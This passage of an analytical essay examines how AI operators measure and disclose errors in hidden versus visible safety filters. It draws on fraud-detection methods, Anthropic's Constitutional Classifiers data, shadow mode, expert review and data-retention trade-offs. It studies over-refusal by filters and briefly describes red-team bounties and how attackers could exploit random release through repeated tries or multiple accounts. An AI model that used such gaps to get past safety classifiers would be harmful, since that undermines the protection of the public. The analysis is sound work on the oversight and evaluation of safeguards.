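The visible filter's monthly count is lower from the fifth month, and its running total is lower from the eleventh. An operator that expects to replace the model within six months might reasonably prefer the hidden filter, unless it can reuse the improved classifier with the next model, as AI companies often can.

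If the visible filter's errors fall by a share *r* each month, it will never make more than 1,000/*r* errors in total. At 30% a month that limit is about 3,333, and the hidden filter will have made more errors than that by the end of its twelfth month. At 10% the limit is 10,000, which the hidden filter takes nearly three years to reach. The next table shows what happens when one or two assumptions change.

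| Change to the example | Visible filter does less harm per month from | Visible filter has done less harm in total from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | Month 11 |
| Feedback cuts visible errors by 10% a month | Month 13 | Month 33 |
| Feedback cuts visible errors by 5% a month | Month 25 | Month 65 |
| A hidden error costs its victim twice as much | Month 3 | Month 5 |
| A hidden error costs its victim three times as much | Month 2 | Month 2 |
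| 10% a month, and a hidden error costs twice as much | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Staff audits cut hidden errors by 10% a month | Month 6 | Never |
| The visible filter lets through 10 more harmful requests a month, each as bad as nine false positives | Month 6 | Month 16 |

A hidden error could easily do two or three times as much harm as a visible one. A programmer who sees a notice loses a minute or has to use another model, while one who unknowingly receives bad code may spend a day looking for the fault. But if a single miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, one extra miss every three months is enough to keep the visible filter from ever matching the hidden one. When misuse could be catastrophic, the choice depends much more on how well secrecy prevents it than on how many students secrecy inconveniences.

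The row about audits is the hardest for opponents of secrecy to answer. The first version of the example assumes that a hidden filter never improves, but the operator can still find errors in its own logs. If audits reduced hidden errors by 10% a month, the hidden filter would make at most 3,000 mistakes in total, fewer than the visible filter's 3,333. The case against secrecy then depends on how much users' reports add to what staff would find anyway.

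There is little real evidence on this. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% about two months after launch, equivalent to a fall of roughly 60% a month, which is twice the rate in the example. But Anthropic could also have rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier this way with a hidden filter.

Individual cases are also hard to interpret. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and was moved to Opus, but soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have fixed the error, but the result for a topic can also change without a fix. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had a debugging question flagged, then raised it again in a new conversation and got an answer from Fable straight away.

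The tables also leave out the people whose requests neither filter affects. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden filter affecting 0.03% of requests could make people worry about 3% of them, and that openly affecting 0.3% would be less disruptive. In ten million requests, the open filter would intervene 27,000 more times, while the hidden one would make people worry about roughly 300,000 requests. If worrying about a request is at least a tenth as bad as having it sent to Opus, the hidden filter is worse. The 3% is only Mowshowitz's illustration, but the safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable while the safeguard was hidden, which suggests that the worry can do harm.

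### Telling users less, later or selectively

Operators can choose something between a full notice and none. The table applies the chain of invented probabilities from the appeals example to four such compromises, again for 10,000 false positives. The compromises that leave some users uninformed use silent rerouting as their starting point.

| What the operator discloses | Steps of the chain it restores | Error labels |
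|---|---|---|
| Nothing (silent rerouting) | None | 6 |
| Total counts only | None | 6 |
| Full notices, but only to verified users | All of them, for those users | 41 |
| Notices to everyone, a week late | Noticing and blaming the filter; complaints and reviews suffer | 86 |
| Immediate notices without a reason | Noticing, blaming the filter and complaining; reviews suffer | 270 |
| Full, immediate notices | All of them | 360 |

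**Leaving out the reason.** An operator might tell the user only that a safety filter changed how the system handled a request. Unlike the customer with the declined card, the user knows who is responsible, but they can't explain how the filter misapplied a rule they haven't seen. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers then uphold 60% of justified complaints instead of 80%. This compromise gives honest users most of what they need, but it does little to answer Anthropic's objection, because the abuser still learns immediately which attempts failed. It makes more sense where the reason is sensitive, as with a stolen card.

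An operator could delay the notice by sending users a weekly list of the requests it had weakened. An abuser who needs to know whether one attempt was caught before choosing the next would get about four rounds of feedback a month instead of hundreds a day, although each list might reveal a lot at once. Honest users would get bad answers until the list arrived, but could then redo the work. The table assumes that 80% of honest users read the list, 90% of those blame the filter, and 2% of those complain. The last figure is low because the task is probably finished by then. The table also assumes that reviewers uphold 60% of the justified complaints.

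An operator that delays telling users about an intervention has to do so before it deletes their requests, or reviewers will have nothing to look at. Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days, so a notice after a week would leave about three weeks for complaints and reviews. Delayed notices work better when the operator has quietly reduced the quality of its help on a long project, such as training a model, than when it has intervened in a conversation with someone in distress, who needed a good reply at the time.

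**Telling only verified users.** *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Fable 5, which, when asked about the policy, suggested telling verified legitimate users about individual interventions. If verified users received a tenth of the false positives, they would supply 36 of the 41 labels in the table. They are also best able to explain a mistake in their own field. But the operator would learn mainly about professional work and very little about school biology, and would have to trust verified users not to pass on what they saw.

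Anthropic already checks the credentials of some life scientists, but it gives them looser filters rather than extra information about the normal ones. This helps the scientists more than a notice would, but, as with OpenAI's vetted access, the operator loses their reports of errors in the normal filters.

Publishing the total number of interventions gives abusers almost no useful information. It doesn't help any individual notice an error, but it does let outsiders watch for the gradual expansion that critics of the hidden safeguard feared. If the monthly figure rose from 0.03% of traffic to 0.3%, journalists and customers would know to ask why. The operator would then have to say whether the filter had become broader or the traffic had changed. Publishing how many of the flags were correct would help show whether the increase was justified.

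## Finding errors without telling the user: lessons from fraud detection

An operator has to find out how many of its flags were correct before it can publish the number. Payment companies have long had to do this with little help from customers. A customer can see that a payment failed, but a vague refusal gives them little reason to contact the company whose filter stopped it. The company also can't tell from the blocked payment alone whether it was legitimate.

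### Waiting for disputes

When a payment goes through, the company can eventually learn whether it was fraudulent, but a cardholder may take weeks to notice and dispute the charge. Manapat, describing Stripe's methods in 2018, allowed 60 days for disputes to arrive. In Manapat's example, the team trains a model on payments from January through September, tests it on October's payments, and puts it into use on 31 December. The team leaves out November and December because much of the fraud from those months hasn't been reported yet.

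A year later, the team trains a new model in the same way, and it looks much worse than the first. Manapat blamed the decline mainly on the first model, though fraudsters do also change their methods. The first model had been blocking the most suspicious payments, so the new data contained no outcomes for them.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system that gets some labels sooner. Simple rules first deny payments that look plainly fraudulent. A classifier then picks out the most suspicious of the payments that go through. Investigators phone those cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine. They have time for only a few calls, so the experiments assumed 100 cards a day. The system counts every other payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month.

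The investigators' labels are recent but cover mainly payments that the classifier already suspected, while the delayed labels cover everything that went through but may be out of date when they arrive. The researchers tried combining the two on more than 75 million online payments over three years, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The most precise alerts came from training a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaging their scores. When all the labels were pooled instead, the delayed ones heavily outnumbered the investigators'.

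The researchers also joined payments from months far apart to imitate a sudden change in behaviour. The share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels was good at choosing which cards to check, but by far the worst at ranking all payments. An AI company that learned only from its flagged requests might have the same problem.

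The investigators got their labels by asking the person who knew the answer, which an operator can't do if it wants to keep its interventions hidden. Even the investigators had no labels for payments that the simple rules denied, because those payments never reached them.

### Releasing a few blocked payments at random

Stripe's solution was to give each payment that its filter would block a small probability *e* of going through anyway, then wait to see whether the cardholder disputed it. Each released payment represents 1/*e* payments that the filter would have blocked, so the analyst counts it 1/*e* times.

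Suppose a filter would block 10,000 payments, but the company lets 200 of them (2%) through. Two months later, cardholders have disputed 140 as fraud, and the other 60 appear to be honest. Each released payment represents 50 of the original 10,000, so the company can estimate that the filter was wrong about 3,000 of them.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a sample. The honest share is 30%, with a standard error of

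√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points,

so the 95% range for the number of wrong blocks is roughly 2,400 to 3,600. Without the release, it could have been anything from zero to 10,000.

The price is the 140 frauds that the company let through. If they averaged $100 each, the estimate cost $14,000. Halving the width of the range would require four times as many releases and about 560 frauds. (On the other side of the ledger, 60 honest customers got what they were trying to buy.)

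The same sample also gives an estimate of how much fraud the filter catches. In Manapat's example, a company handles a million payments and its filter picks out 100,000 of them. The company releases 5% of those, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives 80,000 frauds among the payments the filter picked out. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through, so the filter catches about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

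Stripe could also use the released payments to judge a looser threshold, which it can't do from a filter's ordinary log. Manapat gave an example with two released payments, a fraud that scored 65 and counts five times, and an honest payment that scored between 50 and 62 and counts four times. With the threshold at 50, five of the nine weighted blocks are correct. Raising it to 62 removes the four wrong blocks and still stops the fraud. The team can test any number of thresholds or new models on the same released payments, whereas an ordinary trial would require running each one on live traffic. It can also use the weighted payments to train the next model.

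### Spending the fraud budget where it teaches most

It makes sense to release more of the payments that barely cross the threshold, since these are close calls, than of those with the highest possible score, which are almost certainly fraud. Manapat imagined a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and wants to learn as much as possible from it.

In the table, the 10,000 blocked payments from the first example fall into two bands. The company can release 2% of each band, or 3% of the payments near the threshold and 1% of the rest.

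| | Near the threshold | Well above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked payments | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest payments among them | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| **2% from both bands** | | | |
| Released | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Frauds let through | 32 | 108 | 140 |
| **3% and 1%** | | | |
| Released | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Frauds let through | 48 | 54 | 102 |

If the company estimates each band separately and adds the results, the varied rates also give a range of roughly 2,400 to 3,600, but with 38 fewer frauds.

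A payment company can release too small a share of the payments its fraud filter scores highest. If it releases only one in 10,000, a single honest payment will count as 10,000 when the company estimates the filter's accuracy. Stripe's first chart of its filter's accuracy covered a moving window of 90 days, and the estimates changed sharply whenever one heavily weighted payment entered or left the window.

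The calculation also requires the released payments to be independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore advised releasing or blocking a customer's whole session. This also limits the damage. If the company made a separate 2% draw for every attempt, a thief who tried ten times would have an 18% chance of getting at least one payment through. With one draw per session, the chance stays at 2%.

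### Guessing the missing labels

A lender that doesn't want to make bad loans on purpose can instead guess how rejected applicants would have behaved, based on applicants it accepted. This method, called reject inference, adds no bad loans, but the guesses inherit the mistakes of whatever model produces them.

Suppose the payment company estimates how many of its 10,000 blocks were wrong from its own fraud scores, which average 90% for those payments. It would conclude that 1,000 were wrong, when the true number is 3,000. The company could discover the error by releasing 200 of the blocked payments, because it would expect 20 honest ones and find about 60. More guessed labels wouldn't reveal it, since they would come from the same scores.

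Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested a related remedy, which gave more weight to labelled payments of a kind that investigators seldom checked. This made the alerts less precise. Investigators checked the payments that the classifier rated most suspicious, so the remedy gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from payments above €500. This time the same correction made the classifier perform better than an uncorrected one. It worked because a payment's chance of getting a label depended only on its amount, which the company knew, and not on how suspicious the classifier rated it.

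This is only indirect evidence about reject inference, because the researchers studied fraud alerts, not refused loans. But a lender's records have a similar flaw, since the lender's opinion of an applicant determines whether that applicant ever gets a label. Random release avoids the problem because the company sets each payment's chance of getting a label and can record it.

### A released request has no chargeback

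Sixty days without a dispute suggest that a payment was honest, because cardholders have a good reason to report fraud. If an AI company let the student's giraffe question through, the absence of reported harm would be much weaker evidence that the student was honest, since a would-be poisoner's request might cause no visible trouble either.

The company would therefore have to judge the released request by reading it, which it could have done without releasing it. The release does add some evidence, since the student's next message might, for instance, contain another exam question, which would make the purpose much clearer. But someone who wanted to look like a student could send the same message.

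Releasing flagged requests can also do far more harm than it does in fraud detection. Releasing 2% of the requests flagged by the hypothetical filter in the first section would let through about 20 harmful ones. That may be acceptable for a filter against insults, but one request could be too many if the answer might help someone make a weapon capable of mass harm. If each flagged request had a separate 2% chance of release, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company could draw once per account instead, but attackers can open more accounts.

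An AI company could still use random release for its milder filters. For the most dangerous subjects, where the best rate of random release may be zero, it needs other ways to find its mistakes.

### What shadow mode counts

A new classifier running in shadow mode records its verdicts without acting on them, so an operator can see how often it would intervene before it inconveniences anyone.

Anthropic has published such measurements for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on examples that language models write from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a newer design on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December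 2025 and 1 January 2026. A first check that takes little compute ran on every exchange and passed suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. The complete system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

| Version | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|
| **2025 paper** | |
| Prototype | about 44% |
| Improved version | about 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
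| **2026 paper** | |
| Previous design | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads requests and replies together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% |
| Final version | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38% they contrast it with. The earlier figure was an increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, measured with a filter for one subject. In their own comparison, the previous design refused 0.073%, so the final version cut refusals by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, but testers found ways around them more often.

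These figures all count correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. This makes little difference for a very bad filter. Even if 1% of requests had been harmful, at least 43 of the prototype's 44 percentage points would have been false positives. But if 0.05% of requests were harmful, the final version's flags could all be correct or all be wrong. So as the filter improves, we can learn less about its errors by counting flags, and someone has to read the flagged requests.

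The two stages can also help reviewers look for misses. In ten million requests, the first check would send 550,000 to the second classifier, and the system would flag 5,000 of those. Suppose there are ten misses, nine of them among the 545,000 requests that the second classifier cleared. A reviewer who read only those requests would find one miss in about 60,000, instead of one in a million among all requests, but would not find the tenth miss, which the first check cleared.

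Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to a block, such as whether they would rephrase the request or give up. It also lets dangerous requests through unless another filter is also running. A company can test a new filter on a less capable model's traffic, but people may ask a more capable model for different things.

An operator can also run a looser filter in shadow mode behind a strict one. Before changing the threshold, the operator most needs experts to check the requests that the strict filter blocks but the looser one would release.

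### Expert review and its machine substitute

Reviewers who know that a filter flagged every request they review may expect to find harm. An operator can avoid this by mixing, say, 200 flagged requests with 200 unflagged ones on the same subjects and hiding the filter's scores. The unflagged requests also show how strict the reviewers are. If reviewers call a fifth of ordinary biology questions dangerous, the operator should be wary of their verdicts on the flagged requests.

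Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured share of false positives even when reviewers are equally likely to misjudge harmless and harmful requests. Suppose 90% of flags are false positives and reviewers judge 80% of each kind of request correctly. Out of every 100 flagged requests, they will mark 72 as harmless correctly and another two as harmless by mistake, so the measured share is 74%. The operator would think 26% of the filter's flags were correct, when only 10% were.

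Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a language model in place of human reviewers to pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of cybersecurity-related traffic to two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It then checked how many of those sessions different filters would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

This method is a good way to find false positives in real traffic without telling anyone about a block, because the users were working with other models and didn't have to report anything. But it leaves out any harmless session that the language model didn't recognise as purely defensive. For example, it might leave out a teacher's request for help explaining malicious code to a class, which the safety filter might well flag.

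A language model used as a grader may also make the same mistakes as the filter. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards. Two classifiers they had built from language models agreed with each other more closely than either did with a simple check on the guarded model's internal activity. If a grader from the same family of models as the filter also classifies a harmless question as dangerous, the audit will record the false positive as a correct flag.

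Reviewers also need to know what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's document on Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request in the safety margin could count as a correct block, because Anthropic widened the margin on purpose. In its August announcement about biology, Anthropic had counted very low-risk requests in the margin as false positives. An operator that switched from the August definition to the later one could publish a lower error rate without changing which requests it blocks.

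### Prepared sets of harmless requests

Anthropic sets its thresholds partly with prepared datasets. For the chemical-weapons filter, Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. They searched for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On WildChat, the limits were a 5% false positive rate for single questions and an increase of half a percentage point for longer conversations.

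A filter can meet such a limit and still treat one group of users much worse than others. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to flag exactly 0.1% of WildChat, but the simple internal check flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others. An operator who looked only at WildChat would have thought the classifiers were equally lenient.

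Real traffic can differ from the collection as well. Cunningham and colleagues also set their previous design and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real traffic, the previous design refused 0.073% and the single classifier 0.038%, about half as much. (The two guarded different models in the tests, which might explain part of the difference.)

An operator can reduce these problems by adding collections on subjects close to those its filters cover, such as the exam questions that included the giraffes. The operator will still miss harmless requests that nobody thought to collect. If people start using a model to plan laboratory safety training, a collection from the previous year may contain nothing similar.

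### Comparing the full answer with the restricted one

For a sample of flagged requests, an operator could generate the answer its best model would have given and show it only to reviewers. This would provide some of the evidence that random release would, without giving the answer to a possible attacker. For example, if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 give the same short explanation of natural selection, blocking Fable's answer prevented nothing.

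Different answers are harder to interpret. Fable's may be better because it contains dangerous details, or because the question was harmless but difficult. False positives on difficult questions hurt users most, and the two answers also differ most on those questions. The operator therefore couldn't label every large difference as a correct flag, and would still need someone who understood the subject to judge them. The method also works poorly for long tasks, because the model's next step may depend on files, tools or user replies that the operator can't reproduce.

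*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects some simpler comparisons made by outside testers. Counting Fable's refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's test of graduate-level science by nearly 38 points, but lowered its overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An operator that compared only average quality could easily overlook a filter that blocked almost an entire subject.

A fair comparison also has to use the same tasks. On the Agents' Last Exam tasks that Fable completed alone, Opus 4.8 apparently had a pass rate of 15.8%, seven points below Fable's. The gap was only about five points on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus, but those were different tasks, and Fable had sometimes begun the work. To measure how much the diversions lowered the pass rate, someone would have to run Fable on the diverted tasks without diverting them, which only Anthropic and people with looser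 safeguards could do.

### Outside testers look mostly for misses

AI companies pay outsiders to look for errors, but usually for misses. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the 2025 prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that reliably got past it. According to Sharma and colleagues, 183 of them actively participated, and the company paid out $95,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions.

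The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A filter that refused everything would have done even better on the same test. Anthropic recognised that the refusal rate was impractical and improved the filter, but it couldn't have learned of the problem from the attackers' results.

A company could offer a similar reward for harmless requests that its filter blocks. Testers would know the purpose of their own questions, so they could supply reliable labels. They would probably submit many near-copies of one mistake, as reward hunters tend to, so the number of reports wouldn't measure how common false positives are. The reports would still give the company specific faults to fix. If the intervention were hidden, the company would have to tell these testers when it occurred, without telling ordinary users.

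### Audits without stored requests

Most of these methods require the operator to keep what users write, as Anthropic does with Fable's traffic under its 30-day storage rule. Anthropic can keep requests longer if they are under safety investigation or the law requires it. At first, customers with zero-data-retention agreements couldn't use them for Fable, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* explained.

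Thirty days is half the time that Stripe waited for disputes. If evidence about a request emerges after six weeks, Anthropic will usually have deleted it. The rule also discouraged at least one outside tester. ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of abstract reasoning on Fable 5 because it would have had to leave its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

OpenAI chose differently, telling eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it wouldn't keep their requests and replies after processing them, or make them available for its staff to review. Its existing safety systems for these customers judge each exchange separately, but it was also testing one that looks for patterns across several exchanges. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system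 would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The signal may help OpenAI find an attacker, but its staff couldn't use it to check whether the classifier had misunderstood a harmless question.

| Method | If the operator stores requests for 30 days | If it stores nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | It can count flags and read them | It can only count them |
| Expert review | Staff can read flags up to a month old | Staff have nothing to read |
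| Prepared sets | Works normally | Works normally |
| Comparing answers | It can rerun stored requests | It has to generate and compare both answers while handling the request |
| Outside testers | It has a copy of their questions | Their questions can stay secret |

Customers who refuse storage are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 requests, 4,000 of them from hospitals and drug companies that allow no storage. Ninety percent of those 4,000 flags are false positives, compared with half of the other 6,000. An audit of the stored requests would put precision at 50%, but the true figure is 34%. The audit would also miss the medical questions that the filter most often misjudges.

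In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in which business customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data stored.

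Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that human reviewers can clear false positives, and many customers in regulated industries wanted their own employees to do the reviewing. A hospital's reviewer may be better placed than Anthropic's staff to recognise a routine medical question. But the announcement doesn't describe a way for the reviewer's verdict to reach the people who tune the classifier.

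The hospital could return only the flag's score and the verdict "harmless", without the question itself. That would be enough for Anthropic to estimate precision and adjust a threshold. But Anthropic would have to allow for customers' interest in clearing their own staff, and it couldn't retrain the classifier on a question it had never seen.
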